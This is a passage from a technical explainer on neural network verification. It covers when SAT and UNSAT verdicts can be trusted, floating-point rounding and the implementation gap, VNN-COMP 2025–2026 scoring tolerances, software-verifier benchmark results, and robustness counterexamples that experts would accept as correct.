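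Tightening bounds has no such guarantee, even for ReLU networks. For example, the small network satisfies the property that y is at most 0.5, but with no margin. Tightening shrinks the range of |x| to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and so on towards 0.5. At every step, the model still allows y to be slightly more than 0.5, so the method never proves the property. Splitting on neuron a proves it at once, because the relaxed maximum on each half is exactly 0.5.

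DeepPoly can also become less precise in places when its input range shrinks. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −2 to 3, DeepPoly uses the lower bound r ≥ z for its output r, which rules out an output of 0 at z = 1. If z ranges only from −2 to 1, DeepPoly uses r ≥ 0, which allows that output. Yang and colleagues show that the refinement rounds may therefore fail to converge if the lower bounds keep switching between these two forms.

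Smooth activations cause a different problem, because refining the boxes around a sigmoid never produces an exact model. If a property holds with some margin, the loop can still end once the model's error is smaller than the margin. But if the true maximum equals the limit, every model in the sequence may contain a violation that doesn't occur in the network. Pulina and Tacchella used approximations partly because exact reasoning about functions like the sigmoid is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every such question.

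Ordinary numerical solvers weaken even the guarantee for ReLUs. They accept points that violate a constraint by a tiny amount, so in a fully split subproblem a solver may report an output just above the limit when replaying the input through the network gives an output just below it. Because no neuron is left to split, the tool has to use more precise arithmetic or return "unknown". This can happen with the property "y is at most 0.5", where even a tiny rounding error can change the answer.

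### When the budget runs out

Suppose a verifier checks P1 on the small network, splits on c and then runs out of time. It has proved P1 for x between 0.5 and 1. On the rest of the region, it has an alarm at x = −0.5 that failed replay. The correct answer is "unknown", with 75% of the region undecided. If the tool instead reports the alarm as a violation, it produces a false positive, since P1 is true. The undecided region and the false positive both result from unfinished refinement, and one more split, on a, would have removed them.

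In the 2025 experiments, the baseline left 414 of the 690 queries unsettled after 1,000 seconds, and the greedy version of Oliva settled 271 of those. Oliva returns "timeout" when alarms remain. If the baseline had reported each timeout as "violated", its user would have received 414 unsupported alarms without knowing which were false.

How much of the region remains undecided depends on the kind of refinement. Branch and bound keeps the proofs for the pieces it has finished. A merged network that still has a spurious counterexample gives no proof for any part of the region, because each round checks the whole region at once. Tightening bounds proves the property everywhere outside the remaining ranges. For P2, five rounds would leave |x| ≤ 0.6125 undecided and prove that all other inputs satisfy the limit. More rounds could not remove the whole range, because it contains real violations.

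Yang and colleagues use these leftover ranges to bound how much of a region can violate a property. This version of DeepSRGR adds up the volumes of the boxes it could not rule out, instead of returning "unknown". The total is an upper bound on the violating share, but the network may behave correctly on much of the volume counted. On three ACAS Xu networks, with each region divided into 32 parts, the bound was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of cases and less than a tenth of it in more than 75%.

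## When the model is not the program that runs

Refinement can at best turn an over-approximation into an exact model of N, the network as a function on real numbers. The program on the device rarely computes N exactly, because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the results of its operations. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between N and the program the *implementation gap*.

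Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which represents each value as a fixed number of significant binary digits times a power of two. Single precision (32 bits, the usual choice for neural networks) keeps 24 significant digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between representable values grow with their magnitude. In single precision, the gap just above 1 is about 0.0000001, while the gap just above 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) is 2.

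### Idealisation and over-approximation

Let F(x) be the set of outputs that the deployed program can produce on input x. F(x) may contain several values, because many programs can add numbers in different orders from run to run. A formal model over-approximates the program on R if it allows every output in F(x) for every x in R.

An exact model of N allows only the output N(x), but rounding usually moves the program's output away from that value. When it does, neither the model's behaviour nor the program's contains the other. Such a model is an *idealisation*, because it leaves out rounding. An over-approximation instead allows every output the program can produce, and possibly others.

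This matters most for UNSAT answers. An UNSAT answer for the model is taken to hold for the network because the model allows N(x), but the model may not allow the rounded output F(x). A relaxation of N has the same weakness, because the extra outputs it allows may include F(x) but are not guaranteed to.

| Formal model | Can UNSAT be wrong for the program? | Can SAT be wrong for the program? |
|---|---|---|
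| Exact model of N | Yes | Yes |
| Relaxation of N | Yes | Yes |
| Over-approximation of the program | No | Yes |
| Exact model of the program | No | No |

The input region and the property also change. Szász and colleagues point out that the program receives only representable inputs, and that rounding can turn an unacceptable, slightly negative output into zero, which may be acceptable. Rounding also affects property P2 of the small network (y is at most 0.4), because 0.4 has no exact binary form. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.400000006. Given that number as input, the network outputs the same number, which violates P2 as written. A program that stores the limit in single precision would accept this output, because the stored limit would equal it.

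Otherwise, the small network's output is exact for every single-precision input in [−1, 1], whatever order the program adds in. Rounding can occur only when the program adds a bias of −0.5 and the sum is negative, and the ReLU then replaces the rounded value with zero. A real-valued proof of P1 therefore holds for the program too, though trained networks rarely avoid rounding error in this way.

### Two calculations

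Suppose a program computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between the representable numbers 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. The default rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is zero, here 2²⁴, so the result is 0. In double precision, every step is exact and the result is 1.

A verifier that reasons about real numbers will prove that the result is at least 0.5, but the single-precision program violates this property, so the answer is a false UNSAT. The same verifier will report a false SAT for the property that the result is at most 0.5, which the program satisfies. Both answers are correct for the real-valued calculation.

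The other calculation uses numbers of ordinary size. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is an activation function that programmers use in place of the sigmoid because it takes less computation. On the real numbers it always increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two nearby inputs between which the single-precision version decreases.

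| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15.00000286 |
| 1 + x, exact | 16 | 16.00000286 |
| 1 + x, single precision | 16 | 16.00000381 |
| SoftSign, exact | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign, single precision | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

The addition in the denominator causes this. Single-precision numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and the exact sum for the second input falls halfway between two of them. Rounding raises the sum, so the denominator increases by a third more than it should between the two inputs. As a result, the quotient falls slightly when it should rise slightly.

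Manino and colleagues tested 115 such properties of mathematical and activation functions, including monotonicity and symmetry, on all 32-bit inputs, and 29 of the properties failed.

They also found counterexamples that exist only in the real-valued model. They translated two groups of competition benchmarks into C and replayed the reported violations on the resulting programs. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples (five for one property and six for the other) still produced a violation. These properties may still fail in C on other inputs.

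### The order of operations

Floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). A neuron adds up many products, so the order of its additions can affect its output. ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive a network, doesn't specify that order. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the order varies between runs or machines because processors work in parallel, some software chooses among several convolution algorithms as it runs, and some merges neighbouring layers to save time.

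Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if every property it proves holds for N, and *practically sound* if every property it proves holds for all outputs in F(x), for every representable input x in the region.

Many tools achieve the first kind by interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The interval then contains the real-valued result even though the tool itself computes in floating point. (Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem from rounding in the network.)

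To show that this does not give practical soundness, Szász and colleagues consider a program that only adds fixed, exactly representable numbers, using the same precision and rounding rule for every addition. Neural networks contain such sums, so any problem found in this program also affects them.

Their first proposition is that, for any order of additions, interval arithmetic produces an interval containing both the real-valued sum and the floating-point result for that order. This holds because the outward rounding at every addition allows for whatever rounding the program does. If the verifier follows the order that gives the program's smallest possible result, its lower bound is valid for every order the program might use. The same is true of the largest result and the upper bound. When the program has one fixed order and the verifier follows it, both bounds are valid.

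The next proposition assumes that the program may add numbers in any order. Under any fixed rounding rule, the verifier's interval then misses a possible output for some inputs and some order of the verifier's additions. An example is the sum of 1, 1 and ω in single precision, where ω = 2²⁴. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + ω gets ω + 2 without rounding, so its interval is that single point. A program that computes (ω + 1) + 1 returns ω, because each addition of 1 rounds back to ω. The verifier could therefore prove that the sum is always above ω + 1, even though this is false for the program.

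A verifier can't rely on simple rules to find the order of addition that gives the smallest result. A third proposition shows that adding from largest to smallest can fail. With ω and three copies of 1.25, that order gives ω + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that finding the order that gives an extreme result is NP-hard in general.

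DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic when they add up constants, so the same limits apply to them. DeepZ widens its intervals to allow for the program's rounding, but the last two propositions show that it is also safe only when it follows the extreme order, not in general. For example, when summing ω and nine ones, a program that starts from ω loses every 1 to rounding and returns ω. A verifier that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of about ω + 8. The widening subtracts only about 4, which leaves the bound above the program's result, because it allows for one rounding error at the scale of ω and the program makes nine.

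### How much this matters for ordinary networks

Most of these examples use numbers chosen to make rounding visible, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that refuted the proofs of two verifiers on actual networks. Those verifiers were complete, so they could prove that a region contained no violation even when the nearest one lay just outside it. A cruder method might leave a large enough margin to cover the rounding error.

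*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this idea on a method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. The method applies this bound to the *margin*, the amount by which the output for the predicted class exceeds the output for another class. If the margin at x is greater than L·ε for every other class, no input within distance ε of x can change the prediction. Because L covers the worst case over all inputs, the method usually underestimates how robust the network is.

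The program under test had been formally verified and used exact arithmetic. Murray still found 30 false proofs on each of three image networks before stopping the search. In single precision, they occurred only for ε between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than any change of practical interest. A search around ordinary test images found none for the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3. That search could have missed some, but Murray plausibly attributes the result to rounding errors in these networks being tiny compared with the slack in most proofs.

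Precision changes the picture. With the same networks running in half precision (16 bits), false proofs appeared for ε of up to about 0.009.

For ordinary single-precision networks, the danger is greatest for properties that hold by a very small margin. But a real-valued verifier doesn't measure rounding errors, so its proof doesn't show whether they are small. Networks built to exploit these errors have caused verifiers to give wrong results, including all eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested.

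### Adding a safety margin

Suppose we can calculate a bound E on how far the program's output can differ from N(x) for any input x in the region. Then proving that N(x) is at most c − E throughout the region also proves that the program's output is at most c. If a SAT result gives an input where N(x) exceeds c + E, the program violates the property on that input in every run. When N(x) lies between c − E and c + E, the real-valued model is not enough to determine whether the program's output exceeds c.

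P1 would leave ample margin for this, since y never exceeds 0.5 and the limit is 0.75. The property that y is at most 0.5 leaves no margin, so any positive E would prevent a proof.

Murray calculates the error layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most

α·D + β.

Here α is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β is the rounding error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The calculation is valid only if no number becomes too large for the format, so the method first checks each layer for overflow.

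For a sum of n products, the main part of the rounding error is at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. This bound holds for every order of addition. Applied to the nine ones and ω, it allows an error of about 10, so the lower bound falls from ω + 9 to about ω − 1 and now includes the result ω that DeepZ's widening missed. Finding the exact worst order may be intractable, but a bound that covers all orders is cheap to compute. It is simply looser than necessary.

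The final check requires

margin at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ accounts for rounding in the margin that the program reports at x. L·ε accounts for the change in the real-valued margin between x and another input, and E₂ accounts for rounding at that other input. The method needs both rounding corrections because a rounded program has no useful Lipschitz constant. Its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close.

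The extra terms make some proofs fail. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray's method certified for six networks in single precision. The last column shows the results when the method also ran each network in double precision to measure some of the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

| Network's task | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
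| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 comes from its inputs, which are much larger relative to the permitted change. Rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, while the allowance L·ε depends only on the permitted change. The network's size does not explain this loss, because the 62-class character network has the same architecture and loses little. On the physics task, however, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points.

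The method takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, after up to about three minutes of preparation per network. It certified nothing in half precision, and it does not yet cover activation functions that round, such as the sigmoid, or hardware routines that depart from standard floating-point rules. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but no one has formally verified the Python program used in the experiments.

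### Building rounding into the model

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its bounds at every step instead of calculating one margin at the end. ERAN, the tool collection that contains DeepPoly and DeepZ, does this. Murray compared the new method with ERAN's GPU version of DeepPoly on five image networks, using verified accuracy, which also requires the label to be correct.

Even in a configuration that undercounted its rounding errors, ERAN kept between 1.3% and 70% of its real-valued result on four of the networks, and 99.6% on MNIST. Murray's method, with measurements, kept at least 98.3% on four networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. ERAN's losses are larger because it adds an error term for each product in its analysis, and these terms accumulate with the network's width and depth. The two tools use differently shaped input regions, so comparing each tool with its own real-valued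 result is more informative than comparing their scores directly.

Another approach is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it. Szász and colleagues' first proposition states that interval bounds are then practically sound if the verifier also matches the program's precision and rounding rule. A verification proof holds only for that order, precision and rounding rule, so a new software library or processor may invalidate it. Forcing programs to behave identically on every run also makes them slower and requires more engineering work, according to *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point network computations across different hardware.

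### Using fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of one small step, so sums are exact in any order as long as they stay within range. Rounding still occurs when the program multiplies or converts numbers, but Szász and colleagues note that its error is bounded, which makes practically sound verification possible.

The designer has to divide a limited number of bits between range and precision. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) lists overflow as the third consideration. Overflow can again make the result depend on the order of operations. Suppose a chip stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. It computes 100 + 50 − 60 as 67, but 100 − 60 + 50 as 90. The verifier must therefore also prove that no intermediate sum leaves the range.

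*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that verifying linear properties of finite-precision networks remains in NP, as it is for exact arithmetic, so finite precision does not necessarily make verification harder in theory. For properties about the individual bits of the numbers, the problem is PSPACE-complete with fixed-point arithmetic and with floating-point arithmetic that has a bounded exponent. Researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in NP. General floating-point arithmetic may be harder still.

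These are worst-case results and do not predict running times. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026), a paper about embedded devices, describes the known remedies, including large over-approximations, fixed-point networks and exact real arithmetic, as far too inefficient for practical use. Murray's results show that this judgment is too sweeping for single-precision networks like those Murray tested. It still seems justified for half precision, where neither Murray's method nor ERAN proved anything.

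### Verifying the code itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the program's source code with a general software verifier, which models floating-point arithmetic down to the bit. To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property and an expected answer. The property holds for 450 of the programs and fails for 462.

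The team ran eight established software verifiers on every program, with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | Wrong "holds" | Wrong "violated" | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
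| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

The 3% is small only because the tools rarely reached a verdict. Of the 1,018 verdicts they gave, 225 (22%) were wrong. Of these, 215 were false positives. The other ten are more serious because in each case PeSCo reported a faulty program as correct.

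Size was the main obstacle. The average tool correctly solved 42% of single-layer programs, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In the two categories taken from the neural-network verification competition, it solved 3% and 0%.

More than half of the wrong verdicts concerned individual mathematical or activation functions. Many of these functions call C's standard mathematical library, whose rounding varies between systems and which some verifiers do not fully support. When Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers the source code of one such library, MUSL, CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected programs almost disappeared. But CPAChecker and PeSCo then returned many more verdicts, most of them wrong.

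The expected answers are less certain for 125 of the properties listed as holding, because Manino and colleagues had to rely on the verdicts of real-valued verifiers, the kind of evidence that the benchmark is meant to replace. None of the 225 wrong verdicts involved the categories that contain these properties, so the error count does not depend on these answers.

The benchmark became part of the annual software verification competition in 2026, and some tools did better than before, but improvement has not been steady. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, correctly solved 162 programs, the 2025 version 231 and the 2026 version 114. The 2025 version also gave ten wrong verdicts, while the other two gave none.

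Even a correct proof at this level applies only to the code the tool analysed. The C programs in the benchmark fix one order of operations. If a manufacturer runs the same network with a different library on a graphics processor, the order may change and the proof may no longer apply.

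## When to believe a SAT result

Of all the answers a verifier can give, a SAT result that comes with an input is the easiest to check. The argument for believing it is short:

1. The input x* lies in the region R.
2. The network, run on x*, gives an output outside Y.
3. Therefore the network violates the property.

The property must hold for every input in R, so one counterexample refutes it. For P2 on the small network (y is at most 0.4 on [−1, 1]), x = 0.5 is a counterexample because it lies in the region and the network outputs 0.5.

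### What replay makes irrelevant

Neither premise depends on the verifier. Replay tests the input the same way whether it came from an exact solver, a coarse relaxation, a buggy program or a lucky guess.

SobolBox, an entrant in the annual verification competition, runs the network on widely spread sample inputs and then searches near the ones with the most extreme outputs. It has no formal model of the network. When it finds no violation, it may answer UNSAT, which its own developer describes as unsound. But a violation it does find is as trustworthy as one from an exact solver.

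The same goes for Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Someone who distrusts code written this way can still accept a violation Vibecheck reports, because replaying the input doesn't run any of Vibecheck's code. Its UNSAT answers can't be checked this way because they come with no input to replay.

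Replaying a result still requires trusting the program that performs the replay. It must read the query correctly, check the input against the region, run the network and compare the output with the limit. This is far simpler than verification, but mistakes are possible. Ladner and colleagues point out that the first version of VNN-LIB had no standard parser, so each tool read queries with its own code and accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0 comes with shared parsers.

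When a verifier reports SAT without giving an input, the user cannot check the result by running the network. If the result comes from an over-approximation, it proves nothing about the network, as the false alarms on P1 showed. If the model is exact, the result is as reliable as the solver's code and arithmetic.

### Inputs at the edge of the region

Counterexamples often lie on the boundary of R, because search programs push each input as far as the region allows. Rounding can then move them outside R. Suppose a pixel's value may be at most 0.6. The nearest single-precision number is about 0.600000024, which is just over the limit. A checker that compares it with the exact limit will reject the input, while one that also rounds the limit to single precision will accept it.

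Rounding during replay can produce a false positive. On the narrower region [−0.4, 0.4], the small network outputs |x|, so P2's limit of 0.4 holds there. Suppose a tool reports SAT with x = 0.4 as the counterexample. The replay program converts this to the nearest single-precision number, about 0.400000006, and the network outputs the same number. That output exceeds the limit, but the converted input lies outside the region, so it isn't a valid counterexample. The next number down, about 0.399999976, lies inside the region and gives an acceptable output. A careful replay therefore rounds the input first, then checks both that the rounded input lies inside the region and that its output exceeds the limit.

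A counterexample for an image network may also be an input that no image file can store. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. One benchmark in the 2025 competition permits each value to change by up to 1/255 of that range, which is one whole step. This covers at most three stored values (the original and its neighbours) but infinitely many real numbers. A counterexample that shifts some values by half a step refutes the property as written, but it cannot reach a deployed system that only receives stored images, and rounding its values to whole steps may remove the violation. The user then has to decide whether the property was meant to cover inputs that cannot occur.

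### Narrow violations

The second premise is safe to rely on when the output exceeds the limit by a large enough margin. Let E again be a bound on the difference between the program's output and N(x), and suppose replay gives an output above the limit c. If the output is above c + E, N(x) also exceeds c, so rounding did not cause the violation. If it is above c + 2E, every other program with the same error bound also violates the property on that input.

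Violations of robustness properties can be very narrow because they depend on the difference between two outputs, which may be tiny even when the outputs themselves are not. Single-precision numbers near 12 are about 0.00000095 apart. If two outputs near 12 differ by one such step, adding the terms in another order may change which output is larger.

When a violation is narrow, replaying it on a desktop computer shows only whether it occurs on that computer. A conclusion about a deployed system requires a replay with that system's hardware, software library and precision, and several runs if the order of additions can vary.

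Looking for a clearer violation is often easier. A solver that searches for y > 0.4 on the small network might return x = 0.4000001, where the output exceeds P2's limit by a negligible amount. If the user asks for y > 0.45 instead, the solver has to return an input with |x| between 0.45 and 0.55, where the output exceeds the limit by more than 0.05. If the stricter query is UNSAT, no violation of the original property is that large. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

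### One competition, two sets of results

Their suggestion came from running the 2025 competition, where they had to judge thousands of answers, mostly without knowing the correct ones. As in 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool supplied a valid counterexample.

Each counterexample was supposed to include both the input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from those of ONNX Runtime, which the organisers used to run the networks. The organisers discarded all the reported outputs and judged each claim by its input alone.

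The VNN-COMP'25 organisers discovered that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation on replay and the other allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows the main group of benchmarks. "Incorrect" includes SAT answers without a valid counterexample.

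| Tool | Accepted SAT, both criteria | Accepted UNSAT, zero tolerance | Accepted UNSAT, with tolerance | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
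| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The more lenient test produced more errors because the organisers had no direct way to check an UNSAT answer. They let it stand unless another tool produced an accepted counterexample, so accepting more counterexamples meant refuting more UNSAT answers. In every row, the number of incorrect answers rises by exactly as much as the number of accepted UNSAT answers falls. In total, 433 UNSAT answers changed from correct to incorrect.

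No tool gained a SAT answer from the tolerance. The counts imply that, at zero tolerance, tools on both sides of a disagreement often received points. On one benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification queries, αβ-CROWN received credit for answering every query, with 433 UNSAT and 647 SAT answers. SobolBox received credit for 795 UNSAT answers on the same benchmark, so at least 362 of these must be for queries on which αβ-CROWN received credit for answering SAT.

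NNV's result on an image benchmark shows how much could depend on the choice of tolerance. NNV was credited with 190 UNSAT answers on 200 queries and αβ-CROWN with 29 violations, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 queries. At zero tolerance, NNV came first with 1,900 points. With the tolerance, 19 of its answers became incorrect and its total fell to −1,140. But in the overall ranking, the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place (NNV and nnenum), as Wu noted.

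### Which criterion was closer to the truth?

The lenient criterion was probably right about many of the disputed answers. In one benchmark, every property was violated by design, yet NeuralSAT answered UNSAT 12 times and CORA 18 times, without penalty at zero tolerance. The two tools' error counts later rose by exactly these amounts. SobolBox's 382 additional errors are also easy to believe, since its UNSAT answers rest on sampling and several other tools found far more violations than it did.

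PyRAT's two additional errors are harder to judge. They probably come from a benchmark of 100 queries about camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, where PyRAT was credited with 97 UNSAT answers and three other tools with five violations each. If these movements produce very narrow pixel ranges, a tolerance of 0.000001 could noticeably enlarge the region and admit violations that the original does not contain.

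A tolerance can turn a true property into a false one. P2's limit holds on [−0.4, 0.4], but if inputs may lie up to 0.000001 outside the region, then x = 0.4000005 counts as a counterexample. If outputs may also fall short of a violation by up to 0.000001, then x = 0.3999995 counts as well, although it lies inside the region and its output is acceptable. A verifier that correctly proved the original property would then receive a penalty.

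A fixed tolerance can also be far too generous for one network and too strict for another, depending on the size of their outputs. A difference of 0.000001 is more than a hundred single-precision steps for outputs near 0.1, but only about one step for outputs near 12.

### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers stopped treating inputs and outputs alike. Ladner and colleagues describe a check that compares each input with the original region without any tolerance. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and check the output, with three possible outcomes:

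| Input in the region? | Output on replay | Points for the SAT answer | Can it refute another tool's UNSAT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | Violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Yes or no | Anything else, or input outside the region | −150 | No |

The middle row protects a tool whose counterexample is mathematically valid but fails by a tiny amount in the organisers' environment. It also keeps other tools from losing 150 points over such a doubtful counterexample.

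But a tool can earn the points in that row with a wrong SAT answer. For the true property on [−0.4, 0.4], a tool would receive 10 points for answering UNSAT, and the same 10 points for answering SAT with x = 0.39995, because the output there is within 0.0001 of a violation. This is a reasonable way to score a competition when rounding makes the truth hard to establish, but a user should count only exact violations as refutations, and should count a narrow violation as a refutation only for the program that ran it.

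Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses finite precision, so a different environment could classify the closest cases differently. Keeping the software the same makes a verdict repeatable but doesn't make it true of every implementation. The hardware also varied between tools, because each replay used the processor of the machine that the tool's developers had chosen.

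The 2026 error counts again combine wrong UNSAT answers with SAT answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid. Agate, a new tool, had 955 "incorrect" results and no accepted SAT answer. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples. On the sentence-classification benchmark, Agate received 661 penalties, and other tools found violations on 662 of the queries, so most of those penalties were probably for correct SAT verdicts with invalid counterexamples.

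That explanation does not cover all 955. On a power-grid benchmark, Agate received 15 penalties. αβ-CROWN had proved all but seven of the 69 properties, so at least eight of those penalties must concern proved properties, where only a SAT answer could have been wrong. If the proofs are right, those SAT answers were false positives in the strict sense.

The stricter check on inputs may also have affected NeuralSAT. On the sentence-classification benchmark in 2025, it had 645 accepted SAT answers and no penalties at zero tolerance. In 2026, the same version of its code had 573 accepted SAT answers and 86 penalties. The 2026 total of 659 is close to the 662 known violations, which suggests that NeuralSAT was mostly right about the properties but sometimes supplied inputs that failed the stricter check. The published totals do not separate wrong answers about the properties from inputs that failed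 the check, so this is a guess.

### Real violations that people would not call errors

A counterexample can pass every check described so far without revealing a fault in the network. Suppose a small change to a handwritten 0 closes part of the loop, so that the image now looks like a 6. The network labels it 6, as a person might well do. This still violates the robustness property, which requires the label 0 for every image in the region.

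Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call such cases false positives in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. The term can also mean a reported violation of a property that holds. In the cases they describe, the property does fail, and replay confirms that the verifier's result is correct, but the property itself is wrong because it forbids a reasonable output.

A 2025 study defines false positives using an *oracle*, a function O that represents an expert's judgment and assigns each image one or more acceptable labels. A counterexample x′ is a false positive if the network's label for x′ is in O(x′), and a true positive otherwise. If x′ resembles both a 0 and a 6, then O(x′) = {0, 6} and neither label is an error.

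Because experts could not label thousands of images, Afzal and colleagues used other neural networks instead. For MNIST, they used nine classifiers and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. For CIFAR-10, they used 13 and required four votes. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the requirement step by step and, as a last resort, used the most confident prediction.

They ran αβ-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, using 1,000 random images from each. For MNIST they tested permitted changes of 0.03 and 0.05 per pixel, and for CIFAR-10 only 0.03. Adding up their counts gives:

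| Dataset | Counterexamples | Label accepted by the classifiers | Share | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,320 | 190 | 5.7% | 2.8% to 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,231 | 75 | 3.4% | 2.0% to 4.9% |

The study gives overall rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but these match only the first network and setting for each dataset.

The researchers also inspected the counterexamples for those two settings themselves. On MNIST, the classifiers had classified the network's label as acceptable in 48 cases and as an error in 647. The researchers judged 13 of the 48 to be real errors and 44 of the 647 to be acceptable, so 79 of the 695 counterexamples, or 11.4%, had acceptable labels (the study reports 12.86%). For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives 35 out of 615, or 5.7%. The classifiers had identified fewer than half of the MNIST cases that the researchers considered acceptable, so the larger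 table probably understates how often counterexamples have acceptable labels.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to allow any label that the classifiers accept for the *original* image, instead of requiring one label throughout the region. If the classifiers accept both 4 and 9 for an image, a counterexample must be an altered version that the network labels as something else, such as 8. The table compares the two properties on the first MNIST network with changes of up to 0.03, using the researchers' own judgments.

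| | One label required | Any accepted label allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 682 |
| Judged to be errors | 616 | 660 |
| Judged acceptable | 79 | 22 |
| Proved robust | 294 | 307 |
| Undecided | 4 | 4 |

The share of acceptable cases among the counterexamples fell from 11.4% to 3.2%. Afzal and colleagues conclude that ordinary local robustness can be too conservative, because it may prevent a verifier from declaring a network trustworthy when an expert would. The counts support this for only a few images, since the number proved robust rose by 13, while the number with a counterexample judged to be an error rose by 44. For most of the images with an acceptable counterexample, the region evidently also contained a real error, but the verifier had returned the acceptable one first.

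The new property also has a weakness, because it depends on the classifiers' labels for the original image. If the classifiers wrongly accept an extra label, the network can make the same mistake anywhere in the region without violating the property, and a verifier may return UNSAT even though an expert would object. People therefore need to inspect the accepted labels as well as the counterexamples.

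## When to believe an UNSAT result

An UNSAT result comes with no input to replay. It is a claim about every input in the region, usually infinitely many, and it rests on an argument that the user normally doesn't see:

1. For every x in R, N(x) is one of the outputs that the model allows.
2. The pieces that the verifier examined cover R.
3. On each piece, the model allows no unacceptable output.
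4. Therefore no input in R violates the property.

The argument is valid, so a wrong conclusion means a premise is false. Verifiers are designed to make all three premises true, but the user must also assume that the code follows the design and that the query expresses the intended property.

### Which errors matter

A coarse model can keep a verifier from reaching an UNSAT result, but the coarseness can't make that result wrong. On the small network, interval bounds need several cuts to prove P1 (y is at most 0.75) and an exact model needs none, yet both proofs make P1 equally certain.

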